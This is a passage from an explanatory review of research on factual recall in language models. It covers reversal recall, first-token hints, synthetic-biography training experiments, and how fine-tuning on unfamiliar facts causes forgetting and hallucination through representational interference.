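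That conclusion goes further than the evidence. When the question names Bobby Paterson and the options include Love and Money, the model can start from the band and use the forward fact to check whether Paterson was a member. It can check each of the four options this way, so it doesn't need to recall the band from Paterson's name. A correct answer therefore shows that the model stored the fact in some form, but it may have stored it in only one direction. Wrong options can also be easy to rule out. One of them here is Friends Again, which the question itself mentions as the members' former band.

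In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that training methods that reduce the reversal curse work only if training explicitly makes the model predict the name it would otherwise only read. In the models that succeeded, the activations suggested that each fact was stored as two separate entries, one per direction, with little sign of a single shared entry. The models were trained on reversal benchmarks, so this may not hold for facts that appear thousands of times in a large model's training data. Still, the result means that when a model answers the direct question perfectly but fails the reverse one, the failure can be one of storage as well as recall.

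### Supplying the first token of the answer

Another way to test recall is to give the model a small hint. People with a word on the tip of their tongue can often find it once they hear its first sound. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tried the equivalent on 16 open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with up to 72 billion parameters. They started the model's reply with the first token of the gold answer and had the model complete it using greedy decoding. They excluded questions with one-token answers, because the hint would be the whole answer.

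On three sets of English questions, the hint corrected between 22% and 49% of each model's errors. Llama-3.1 8B got 4,628 of 12,253 questions wrong without the hint. The hint corrected 46% of these errors but turned 5.5% of the model's right answers wrong. For this model, the first token alone corrected more errors than all longer hints combined. Larger models made fewer errors, but the hint corrected a similar share of them, between 40% and 50% for almost all models with more than a billion parameters.

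A hint contains information, so a correct answer after a hint may be a guess. Someone who is told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris without knowing the fact. Sok and colleagues ran several controls for this, some better than others.

- **Other openings.** A random first token lowered accuracy by about 23 points on average, and a neutral phrase introducing the answer changed almost nothing. The most probable wrong token lowered accuracy by 7 to 15 points in two Llama models. So the gain needs the correct token. But a guesser would also do better with a correct hint and worse with a false one, so these controls can't tell guessing from recall.
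- **Shared openings.** If hints worked by giving the answer away, they should work best when only one answer in the dataset starts with that token. The researchers looked at questions where none of the model's own likely first tokens could begin the gold answer. There they compared the hint with the best result from any of those likely tokens. The hint's advantage was 8 points for unique openings and 10 to 16 points for openings shared by 2 to 20 answers. This is some evidence against guessing, though a token that starts twenty answers in a dataset may start only one Olympic city.
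- **Swapped openings.** This is the strongest control. Take a question about the 1900 Olympics (Paris) and one about the 1948 Olympics (London). Each question receives both openings, so each opening is right once and wrong once, and a token that is simply easy to continue can't favour either side. The researchers paired thousands of questions with the same type of answer and kept those for which the model gave the two openings similar probabilities, within a factor of about 2.7.

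In the swapped test, the models changed their original answer about as often after a wrong opening as after a right one. Because they follow almost any hint, a corrected answer is weak evidence of knowledge. However, the later tokens were more predictable to the model after the right opening in 60% to 67% of cases, depending on the model, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The effect is real but modest. If a model always continued the right opening more confidently when it had stored the answer, and did so half the time when it hadn't, 60% to 67% would mean it had stored the answer to only 20% to 33% of these questions. The test used only questions where the right opening was not among the model's likely ones, and recall may be better for the rest. An association with the subject could also make the right opening easier to continue, just as it may explain some of what probes detect.

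Sok and colleagues also checked whether the models could reach the corrected answers without a hint, by sampling 16 answers with step-by-step reasoning for each question. For Llama-3.1 8B, at least one of the 16 was right for 77% of the errors that the hint had corrected, compared with 59% of all its errors. Sok and colleagues describe this as the criterion that Calderon and colleagues use for a fact that is encoded but not recalled, but it is considerably weaker. Calderon and colleagues test encoding with the original passage and require most of the answers to be right, while Sok and colleagues count a single right answer in 16, which will sometimes be luck.

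Many errors in the experiment could still be traced to the first token of the answer. The model was most uncertain there, and that uncertainty predicted errors almost as well as the average over the whole answer. The hint corrected about two-thirds of the errors in which the right first token had been the model's second to fifth choice, but under a third of those in which it had ranked below a thousand others. When the right token had ranked near the top, the model probably could have recalled the fact but began its answer with the wrong token.

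Finding the right continuation is harder without the correct answer as a guide. Having Llama-3.1 8B try 36 possible first characters and keep the continuation it was most confident in helped little, because the model was usually more confident in its own wrong answer.

### Errors on facts the model knows

The hint corrects a wrong answer. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, instead started with facts that a model reliably gets right and looked for prompts that make it fail. If a changed prompt produces an error on such a fact, the cause can't be missing knowledge.

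The researchers tested Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Each prompt began with three example questions and their answers. Each model then gave one greedy answer and five answers sampled at temperature 0.5. A fact counted as known if all six answers were right and as unknown if all six were wrong. On TriviaQA, about 66% of the facts were known and 30% unknown, and the researchers set aside the few with both right and wrong answers.

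They then asked about the known facts again with four kinds of changed prompt. One told the model to be accurate and truthful. Another imitated a speaker with a particular manner, such as hesitancy. The third placed the question in a story with spelling mistakes about two students, Alice and Bob, who only need to pass a hard test. The last imitated ordinary requests to an assistant.

All of the prompts caused errors on some known facts, about 4% to 6% of them in TriviaQA and 7% to 14% in Natural Questions. Llama had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" when the prompt asked for truthful and accurate replies. The Alice and Bob story was designed to encourage mistakes, but it caused only slightly more than the ordinary requests.

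That similarity suggests that the content of the instruction may not be the main cause. The changed prompts also contained one solved question, while the knowledge test used three. Testing a prompt with one solved question and no instruction would show how many errors come from that difference alone. Models make errors on known facts whatever that test shows, but any claim about what triggers those errors depends on its result.

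Faulty questions are unlikely to explain why models make errors on facts they know, because such questions should cause errors in every model. Simhi and colleagues compared the errors of two models on facts that both knew and found little overlap, between 0.09 and 0.16 on a scale where 1 means identical sets of errors.

They next tested their division into known and unknown facts by *steering*, which means adding a fixed list of numbers to a model's activations while it answers. To get the list, they averaged the activations for correct answers (F) and for errors (H) and took the difference. The activations E then become

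E′ = E + α(F − H)

where α sets the strength of the push. Steering adds no information about any particular fact, so it should mostly help where the model already has the answer. It corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known facts in TriviaQA and only 5% to 7% of the errors on unknown ones. The difference had the same sign for all three models and all four kinds of prompt.

This result supports the division, with two reservations. Simhi and colleagues computed one list from errors on known facts and another from errors on unknown facts, and used each list only on the kind of error it came from. The difference in results could therefore come from the lists as well as the facts, and applying both lists to both groups would separate the two effects. Errors on known facts may also be easier to correct with any disturbance, since the right answer was recently the model's first choice. Adding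 random numbers of the same overall size would test that. Steering left about four in five errors on known facts uncorrected, so its failure on a single question is weak evidence that the model lacks the fact.

Models were also confident in some of their errors on known facts. Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in three ways, for example by the probability of the answer's first token, and for each measure chose the cutoff that best separated correct answers from errors. Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known facts still counted as confident, depending on the model, the dataset and the measure. These errors recurred across different prompts more often than other errors on known facts did, so random variation is an unlikely cause. A system that withholds an answer whenever the model is uncertain would not catch these errors, even though the model can answer the same question correctly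 under another prompt.

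## What do experiments with invented facts show?

The tests of recall described so far use models that have already been trained, and researchers rarely know what text those models were trained on. A model that correctly states where Abraham Lincoln was born may have drawn the answer from a biography, or its training text may have included a web page with the same question and its answer. Deleting the question and retraining the model would still leave paraphrases and translations in the text. Many researchers therefore train models on facts about invented people, places or medicines. They then know how often each fact appeared in the training text and in what words, and they can be sure the model did not learn it anywhere else.

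### One invented biography

For *Physics of Language Models*, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li invented 100,000 people. They built each full name from lists of 400 first names, 400 middle names and 1,000 last names, and allowed no duplicates. They then drew five attributes at random for each person: a birth date, one of 200 birth cities, one of 300 universities, one of 100 subjects and one of 263 employers. A sixth attribute, the city of work, is wherever the employer has its headquarters. To write a biography, a program picks one of about 50 sentence templates for each attribute and fills in the details. These are two versions for the same person:

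| Attribute | First version | Reworded version |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996. | Anya Briar Forger came into this world on October 2, 1996. |
| Birth city | She spent her early years in Princeton, NJ. | She originated from Princeton, NJ. |
| University | She received mentorship and guidance from faculty members at Massachusetts Institute of Technology. | She pursued advanced coursework at Massachusetts Institute of Technology. |
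| Subject | She completed her education with a focus on Communications. | She dedicated her studies to Communications. |
| Employer | She had a professional role at Meta Platforms. | She developed her career at Meta Platforms. |
| City of work | She was employed in Menlo Park, CA. | She gained work experience in Menlo Park, CA. |

The program can also shuffle the sentences or repeat the full name in each one.

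Because the draws are random, a person's name gives no clue to the other facts about them. BERT could guess from the name that Jean Marais spoke French, but a model that guesses Forger's university will be right about once in 300 tries. The city of work is easier to guess. About 14% of the companies have their headquarters in New York, so a model that always answers "New York" does fairly well.

A later part of *Physics of Language Models* counts each appearance of a fact in training as one exposure. With 50 templates per attribute and sentences in any order, one person has about 11 trillion (50⁶ × 6!) possible biographies. A fact can therefore have a thousand exposures without the same biography appearing twice.

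### When can a question reach a memorised fact?

Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model with 124 million parameters from scratch on only the biographies. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on the same questions about the other half. The fine-tuning teaches the model what a question looks like, and the test measures whether it can answer questions about people who appeared only in the biographies.

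At first each person had a single biography, with the sentences always in the same order. The model memorised these texts almost perfectly, predicting the first token of an attribute correctly more than 99% of the time, but it answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. It got 33% of the birth dates right, which accounts for 5.5 of the 9.7 percentage points. Guessing New York for another attribute could account for about two more, which leaves almost nothing for the other four attributes. A model with 682 million parameters still failed even after 1,350 passes through the biographies.

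Varying the text made a large difference:

| Biographies for each person | Test questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One, in the fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, in a random order | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, all in the fixed order | 41% |
| One wording in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes to predict each attribute from the model's activations at different points in a biography. In the model that had seen one fixed biography per person, the probe for the employer was right only about 2% of the time until just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to almost 100%. The model had apparently tied the employer to all the text before it, such as "born on October 2, 1996, and studied communications at MIT, so works at Meta". A question contains only the person's name, which isn't enough to prompt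 the employer. In the model that had seen five varied biographies per person, the probes could predict all six attributes almost perfectly before the first one appeared.

Calderon and colleagues would count Forger's employer as encoded, because the model can complete the original text. But even after fine-tuning on questions, the model could not recall it when asked. The way training text is written can therefore be one cause of recall failure.

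In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each, and fine-tuned the model only on questions about them. Accuracy on the original people, who still had one shuffled biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding general text instead did not have this effect. A model that reads varied biographies of famous people may learn to attach facts to names in general, including the names of people it reads about in only one text. The result weakens the explanation that real models fail to recall obscure facts because few documents state them in different words.

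The timing of the questions also affects accuracy. When the researchers mixed the questions about half of the people into pre-training instead of saving them for fine-tuning, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even though each person had only one fixed biography.

### How do size and training length affect false statements?

In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) controlled the training text but used real facts. They trained models with 3 million to 1.6 billion parameters on triplets from Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of facts. The training text contained only the triplets, with markers for the subject, relation and object. Each triplet appeared once per epoch, or pass through the training data. They counted an answer as false if it matched none of the objects recorded for that subject and relation.

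On a fixed set of facts, larger models and models trained for longer made fewer false statements. But even the largest model, after the longest training on the smaller set of about 6.5 million triplets, was wrong on about 5% of its training facts. Greedy decoding reduced this to about 1.5%. However, many of the questions have several right answers, such as the tracks on an album, and the models produced fewer of these answers at low temperatures.

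The models needed 20 or more epochs to get close to the lowest error rate, whereas developers usually train on ordinary text for one or a few. The error rate rose with ten times as many triplets, because a model of the same size had more to memorise. These numbers probably don't apply to ordinary text, which repeats many facts within a single epoch.

The best models correctly guessed up to half of the facts left out of training, though very long training eventually made them less accurate on these facts. Guessing this well would be impossible with randomly drawn biographies, and it means that some correct answers about training facts may be guesses too.

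Hron and colleagues also trained detectors to flag false statements and concluded that errors are harder to detect in larger models. Their measure does not justify this conclusion because it depends on precision, the share of a detector's alarms that are right, which falls when errors are rare. Suppose a detector catches 80% of false statements and wrongly flags 10% of true ones. If half of all statements are false, 89% of its alarms are right. If only 5% are false, 30% are right, although the detector is just as good at telling true and false statements apart. The larger models made fewer errors, so their detectors would score lower for this reason alone. The researchers mistakenly say that the measure does not depend on the error rate, though they list the imbalance as a limitation. The AUC used in the probe studies would have avoided the problem.

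### When does a model begin to know anything?

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) adapted the invented biographies to follow how a model learns throughout training, which final error rates don't reveal. Most of their experiments used a small model with 44 million parameters. For each person, they held back some sentence templates and used them to write the test biographies, so the model couldn't succeed by repeating a memorised sentence.

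Their main measure is the loss, which for a single prediction is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct token. Suppose there are 200 equally common birth cities, each one token long. A model that has learned this but nothing about any particular person does best by giving every city a probability of 1/200, for a loss of ln 200 ≈ 5.3. If the average loss is lower, the model must have learned something about individuals.

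The loss first dropped quickly to the reference point, as the model learned which cities, dates and employers are common. It stayed there for a long time, then fell further as the model began to connect people with their attributes. The length of this plateau was almost proportional to the number of people, so each person appeared roughly the same number of times before it ended, however many people there were.

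Zucchet and colleagues suspected that during the plateau the model was learning which earlier tokens to use. These models use *attention*, a set of weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. To predict Forger's employer, the model has to draw on her name instead of the words nearby. The researchers saved one model's attention patterns at several points in training, then trained new models from scratch with those patterns imposed on them. Models given patterns from after the plateau had no plateau. Models given patterns from very early in training learned even more slowly than models given untrained patterns. Because the researchers set the patterns themselves, the experiment shows that attention patterns affect how fast the model learns, not just that the two are correlated.

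They also made some people more common than others, with the frequency of the person at rank *r* proportional to 1/*r*^α, so everyone is equally common at α = 0. The plateau was shortest with α between 0.6 and 0.8, but an uneven distribution slowed later learning about the rarest people. Training on a small group first and then on everyone worked better than either fixed distribution. This fits the celebrity experiment, in which frequent, varied text about some people helped the model learn about others.

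The same model then had to complete biographies of people who had never appeared in training. The ideal response is to spread the probability over all the common values, which gives the reference loss. Once the model began to learn about the people in its training data, its loss on unseen people exceeded this reference because it put too much probability on particular wrong answers. It was still less confident about unseen people than about those it had seen. Zucchet and colleagues call this overconfidence hallucination and conclude that it emerges together with knowledge. However, every training biography stated all six attributes, so the model never saw an example in which the right continuation was to leave one out.

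When the researchers fine-tuned the model on new people, it lost much of what it knew about the old ones within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing old biographies into the new data only partly prevented this loss. The attention patterns hardly changed, so the damage was probably to the stored facts themselves.

### Producing a fact and recognising it

The biography experiments measure whether a model can produce an attribute. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, also measured whether it could verify one. They invented 150 facts on subjects such as medicine and politics, for instance that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and wrote ten sentences for each. They fine-tuned eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on these sentences. The models then had to name the cure, accept the right cure and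 reject a wrong one. The verification score is

(share of correct statements accepted + share of wrong statements rejected) / 2

so a model that always says yes scores 50%.

In all the models, verification improved before production. Most of the gap closed with further training, though it never closed in one small model, Phi-4 Mini. After the models were then trained on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off higher.

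If a single association slowly grew stronger, the model would pass the verification test before it could produce the fact, so the order in which the two abilities appear does not require two separate kinds of memory. Suppose there are 1,000 possible cures and the model ranks the right one 100th. The right cure then beats a randomly chosen wrong one 90% of the time, but greedy decoding will never produce it.

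In a further experiment, Davidson and colleagues changed the answer in every training sentence and continued training. The models soon produced only the new answer, but they accepted both the new and the old one as correct. No training sentence stated that the old answer was now wrong, and the word "cure" doesn't rule out a second cure. The result would be more worrying for relations that allow only one answer at a time.

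The researchers then looked for the same patterns on real facts in commercial models from OpenAI and Google. They used share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024, assuming that the web covers share prices best and lottery numbers worst. The models mostly could neither verify nor produce old, poorly covered facts. They could verify but not reliably produce facts in between, and could do both with recent, well-covered facts.

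For basketball games from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 produced the right score 50% of the time, accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. The average of the last two figures gives a verification score of 84%, but some of that comes from lucky guesses. Judging 68% of the scores from knowledge and guessing the rest at random would also give 84%. Allowing for guessing cuts the gap between verification and production from 34 points to 18.

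Davidson and colleagues used pop charts to test updated facts, because the song at a given rank often changes from week to week. Models were worse at rejecting a wrong song if it had held that rank the week before or after than if it was picked at random from the top ten. Davidson and colleagues took this as a sign that old and new answers coexist in the model. But a song that was third last week is often near third this week, so a model that stored only the song's approximate position would make the same mistakes.

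### The same world under other names

Invented names can also show how much existing models rely on memorized facts. For *SynthWorlds*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) took 161,000 connected facts from Wikidata and had a language model write more than 6,000 linked documents about them in two versions. One version uses the real names. In the other, Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent, Toronto becomes Metrovale, and the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. Only the names differ, so answering a question requires the same reasoning in both versions.

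The researchers wrote 1,200 questions that combine two to four facts, such as who gave his name to the city where Ryan Reynolds was born. They define the *knowledge advantage* as

KA = score with real names − score with invented names

Six models first answered without documents. On a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, they scored about 20 out of 100 with real names and close to zero with invented ones, so the 20 points came from memory.

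Giving the models a search tool did not always shrink their advantage with real names. With a single search, the advantage grew by 4.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, because the search system found the right documents more often when the names were real. When the models could alternate between searching and reasoning, the advantage was 5.2 and 10.3 points smaller, respectively, than without search. When the researchers gave the models the right documents mixed with some irrelevant ones, the models did at least as well with invented names as with real ones.

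That last comparison is an important control. It suggests that invented names, at least plausible ones, are no harder to read or reason about than real ones, so low scores without documents reflect missing knowledge.

In a second task, the models had to get from one page to another by clicking links. When they could see only the links, they reached the target 20 to 30 percentage points more often with real names. Their reasoning traces help explain why. In 48% of its steps in the real-name version, GPT-5-mini mentioned something it had not read on any page, for example that Ghent is in Belgium and so probably links to pages about Brussels. Letting the models read the pages narrowed the advantage by 9.3 points for GPT-5-mini and 7.0 for Gemini, but did not remove it.

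### Do models learn invented facts in the same way?

Gekhman and colleagues avoided invented facts in their fine-tuning study because they saw a flaw in each of the two main ways to make them. If both the subject and the object are invented, the experiment covers only a small part of what models normally have to learn, because new facts are mostly about subjects already in the model's training data. If the subject is real and the object is false, as in "Barack Obama was born in London", the model may have already learned the true answer, in which case training would overwrite a fact instead of adding one.

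This objection applies most directly to *The Future of Facts*, which adds invented facts to models already trained on many real ones. It applies less to the biography studies, because a model trained from scratch on invented people has no real people to compare them with and so can't treat them as fictional.

Those studies have a different weakness, which is that their world is too tidy. Real attributes depend on one another, since people often work near where they studied, and a model can use such patterns to learn or to guess. Real text also mentions most facts in passing, among many other things, while every sentence of an invented biography states one. The models are small, too. These differences probably affect the numbers more than the direction of the results, but that is a judgement, and the evidence from real facts is uneven:

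| Conclusion | Evidence from real facts |
|---|---|
| Varied wording makes memorised facts available to questions | *Physics of Language Models* cites a later study that confirmed its results on Llama-7B, a model pre-trained on ordinary text |
| Larger models and more repetition reduce false statements | Hron and colleagues used real facts, and Kandpal and colleagues found the same direction with ordinary text; the exact error rates have no such support |
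| Fine-tuning on new facts damages old ones | Gekhman and colleagues found a related decline after long fine-tuning on real facts |
| Models can verify a fact before they can produce it | The share prices, scores and lottery numbers fit, but nobody controlled how often the models had seen them |
| Models still accept an old answer after an update | The pop charts fit, but so does a vague memory of a song's rank |
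| Knowledge follows a plateau, and overconfidence about strangers appears with it | Zucchet and colleagues showed this for invented people only |

Using real events from after a model's training ended would avoid both flaws that Gekhman and colleagues describe. The winner of a new election often already appears in the model's training data, and the model has no earlier correct answer to overwrite. Researchers could continue training the model on either one document about each of several hundred such events or five differently worded versions. If varied wording helps as much as it did for Anya Briar Forger, the model should answer far more questions about the events correctly with five versions, even when the total number of exposures is the same.

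## Does teaching a model new facts make it hallucinate?

Developers fine-tune a model on example answers, some of which contain facts it never learned. In 2023 the machine-learning researchers John Schulman and Yoav Goldberg, among others, suggested that such examples do harm, because training on an unknown fact rewards the model for producing a name or date without stored knowledge to support it, and the model may then do the same on other questions. Gekhman and colleagues tested this conjecture in their 2024 fine-tuning study.

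Comparing two ordinary datasets would not test this well. A dataset with more new facts probably also differs in size and covers different subjects.

### Changing only the share of new facts

Gekhman and colleagues used SliCK to label EntityQuestions facts as Known or Unknown to PaLM 2-S, then built several fine-tuning sets of exactly 6,142 questions each. The sets differed only in their percentage of Unknown examples. That percentage was applied within each of 12 relations, such as birthplace, so every set had the same number of questions about each relation. Because the training and test questions did not overlap, a change in the test score had to come from how well the model used facts it had learned before fine-tuning.

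They trained each model for 50 epochs and tested it on separate development questions after each epoch. Accuracy on the test questions fell as the share of Unknown examples rose, regardless of how long the training lasted.

This result fits the conjecture, but the score could also have fallen just because the model saw fewer useful examples. The size of the set was fixed, so every Unknown example replaced a Known one. The researchers therefore deleted the Unknown examples from each set and trained new models on what was left, so a set with 25% Unknown examples shrank by a quarter. If Unknown examples are merely useless, deleting them should not change the score.

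Including Unknown examples changed almost nothing when training stopped at the epoch with the best results on the development questions, which came after 5 to 10 epochs. After 50 epochs, models trained with Unknown examples did much worse than models trained without them, and the gap grew with the share of Unknown examples. Long training on Known examples alone did very little harm, so the length of training alone cannot explain the damage.

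The models also learned the Unknown examples more slowly. By the best epoch, they had learned most of the Known examples but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. The damage appeared later, as they learned the rest of the Unknown examples.

Gekhman and colleagues summarised this with a linear regression fitted to the results after each epoch:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (Known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 × (Unknown examples learned / all examples)

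For a set that is half Known and half Unknown, the formula gives 36.9 + 7.3 × 0.5 = 40.6% when the model has learned only the Known half, and 40.6 − 8.3 × 0.5 = 36.4% when it has learned both halves. The measured accuracy was 43.0% at the best epoch and 38.8% after 50 epochs. The formula is more than two points too low both times, but it predicts the size of the drop correctly.

The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.86), but this is weaker evidence than it seems because successive epochs of one training run are not independent observations. The formula also underestimates the damage in the extreme case, where all the training examples are Unknown and the model has learned every one. It predicts 28.6% accuracy there, but the measured accuracy was 25.8%.

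The last control tested whether Unknown examples also lowered accuracy on relations that never appeared in training. Gekhman and colleagues set aside 12 relations, then dropped five that were too similar to the training relations, such as place of death, which resembles place of birth. On the remaining seven, including "Who founded [E]?", Unknown examples lowered accuracy by up to 6 points, compared with up to 14 on the trained relations. Training a model on unfamiliar facts, such as the locations of obscure villages, can therefore make it worse at answering different kinds of questions, such as who founded a company.

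### Which examples help, and which answers disappear

The researchers also trained models on one SliCK category at a time, again with 6,142 examples each:

| Fine-tuning examples | Accuracy at the best epoch | Accuracy after 50 epochs | Accuracy on HighlyKnown questions after 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown only | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown only | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown only | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
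| Unknown only | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% | 95.5% |

The model did best after training on MaybeKnown facts, which it had previously got right with some prompts and wrong with others. Training on these instead of the best-known (HighlyKnown) facts raised accuracy on MaybeKnown test questions from 60.1% to 69.9% at the best epoch and barely lowered it on HighlyKnown ones. The natural mixture did equally well when training stopped early, so a developer who stops in time may not need to sort the data.

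When the model was trained only on Unknown examples, accuracy fell from 37.5% at the best epoch to 25.8% at the fiftieth. Most of that fall came from facts the model had known best. HighlyKnown questions make up 24% of the test set, and accuracy on them dropped from 95.6% to 55.8%, which lowered overall accuracy by 9.4 points. Lower accuracy on MaybeKnown questions took off another 4.2 points.

Accuracy on WeaklyKnown questions instead rose from 6.5% to 12.2%. One possible reason is that facts a model recalls reliably tend to have common answers, so training on less familiar facts makes it more likely to give rare ones.

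### Replacing unknown answers with "I don't know"

Gekhman and colleagues then took the half-and-half set and replaced the answer to every Unknown question with "I don't know". The model was 61.8% accurate on the questions it still answered, both at the best epoch and after 50 epochs. They conclude that relabelling seems to reduce the damage from long training.

That percentage is hard to compare with the original 43.0%, because a model that declines the hard questions will do better on the rest. Multiplying it by the share of questions answered gives a fairer picture:

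| | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers, best epoch | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know" labels, best epoch | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| Original answers, 50 epochs | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" labels, 50 epochs | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

Relabelling removed more than half of the wrong answers, but also some right ones. The number of correct answers still fell with longer training, by about two points instead of four. This is better for a user who would rather get no answer than a false one.

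Katie Kang and colleagues reported a related result in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024). As Gekhman and colleagues describe it, a fine-tuned model responds to questions it can't answer in the same way that its training examples answered unfamiliar questions. It gives a confident name if the answers in those examples were confident names, and tends to say "I don't know" if that was the answer it was trained on. The relabelling experiment fits this well, since the model declined 41% of the test questions after training on a set that taught it to decline half.

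Relabelling does not show why new facts do harm, though. It removes both the example of a baseless answer and the new fact the model would have to store. We would therefore expect an improvement whether the cause is a habit of guessing or damage to stored facts.

### What the accuracy figures can support

Gekhman and colleagues use "hallucination" narrowly, to mean a wrong answer after fine-tuning about a fact the model knew before. They measure how often this happens by the fall in test accuracy. This is reasonable for their test because the model never had stored answers to the Unknown questions, so nearly all of any change in accuracy must come from facts it did know.

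But this measures lost answers, which is only part of the conjecture. Schulman and Goldberg worried that a model would learn to make things up. In this experiment the model answered every question unless it had trained on "I don't know", and it got nearly all the Unknown ones wrong whatever its training, so it could not invent answers more often. To measure a change in willingness to guess, researchers would have to start with a model that sometimes declines to answer and count how often it stops declining.

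The study also covers only one model and answers of a few words, and it did not mix in other tasks, as developers normally do. In long answers, it is harder to tell which claims are new to the model.

*Gradual Learning* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2024) later extended the experiment to Qwen2-7B and LLaMA3-8B, sorting facts in the same way and training on MaybeKnown facts only. Although these facts are relatively safe to train on, 21% of the facts that were HighlyKnown before training dropped to a lower category in Qwen2, as did 14% in LLaMA3.

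Some of these drops are due to chance. A fact that a model gets right 95% of the time has only a 60% chance of passing ten greedy tests in a row, so it could be classed as HighlyKnown in one round of testing and MaybeKnown in the next. Chance is unlikely to explain why other facts went from ten correct greedy answers to none. This happened to about 9% of the HighlyKnown facts in Qwen2 (the lowest two categories combined) but only 1% in LLaMA3.

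### Lost capacity, imitation or interference?

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, looked for the cause. They first repeated the main result by training Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts. They tested the model only on HighlyKnown facts held out of training, which measures lost answers more directly than accuracy on a mixed test set. Accuracy peaked at 93% after one or two epochs, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the Unknown facts. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, lost 11 to 12 points. When Qwen 2.5 1.5B was trained on the known facts alone, its accuracy stayed near 96%.

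They then compared three explanations. The model may run out of *capacity*, so new facts push out old ones. It may *imitate guessing*, which is the original conjecture. Or the new facts may *interfere* with old facts about similar things, because the model represents similar names with similar activations, so a change meant for one name also affects the others.

Kaplan and colleagues tested these explanations by teaching a model which real country each of a set of invented places was in. In one condition the places had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. In the other they had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question, the kind of answer and the number of facts were the same in both conditions, so a shortage of capacity or a general habit of guessing should do similar damage in both. Interference should do much more damage when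 the names resemble real ones.

The model learned all the new facts in both conditions. Its accuracy on held-out facts about real places fell by about 39 points with a million name-like places, but by only 4 with a million codes. Replacing the real countries with invented ones or codes barely changed either figure.

Kaplan and colleagues also made names in between by replacing one or two pieces of a name-like place with pieces of code. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's activations for each kind of name were to those for real cities, on a scale where 1 means that they point in exactly the same direction. They then trained the model on 10,000 facts of each kind:

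| Invented names | Similarity to real cities before training | Accuracy lost on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

A model with only 1.5 billion parameters stored a million new facts and kept nearly all the old ones it was tested on, which is good evidence against the capacity explanation. Forgetting also rose steadily with similarity, which supports interference. The researchers measured the similarity before training, so it cannot be a by-product of forgetting.

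The evidence against imitation is weaker. The model could learn to guess when a question contains an unfamiliar place name, and treat questions about codes as a separate task. That habit would carry over from Bergadena to Milan but not from Loc_fcfb46ee to Milan, which is the pattern the experiment found. The held-out questions also concern facts that the model knows well, where a habit of guessing when unsure should do little harm. So the experiment makes imitation a less likely cause of *lost* facts, which is compatible with Kang and colleagues' finding about what a model does with questions it could never answer.

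### A formula for interference

To explain why similarity should matter, Kaplan and colleagues treat the model's memory as a table that links an internal representation of each subject to its answer. Suppose fine-tuning teaches the model that Bergadena is in Greece. In their simplified mathematics, this changes the score of any answer *y* to a question about Milan by

change in score = η × (push towards *y* from the new fact) × ρ

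where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and ρ is the overlap between the representations of Bergadena and Milan. If ρ is zero, the new fact leaves Milan alone. If it is large, the score for Greece rises for Milan as well, and with enough such pushes Greece can overtake Italy.

Over many new facts, the pushes partly cancel, but their spread grows with

S = ρ₁² + ρ₂² + … + ρ_M²

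where *M* is the number of new facts. The chance of forgetting an old fact should rise with S and fall with the lead that its correct answer had before fine-tuning. The second prediction fits the results for MaybeKnown facts, which start with a smaller lead. Qwen 2.5 1.5B lost about 21 points on those, and about 13 on HighlyKnown facts by the same way of counting.

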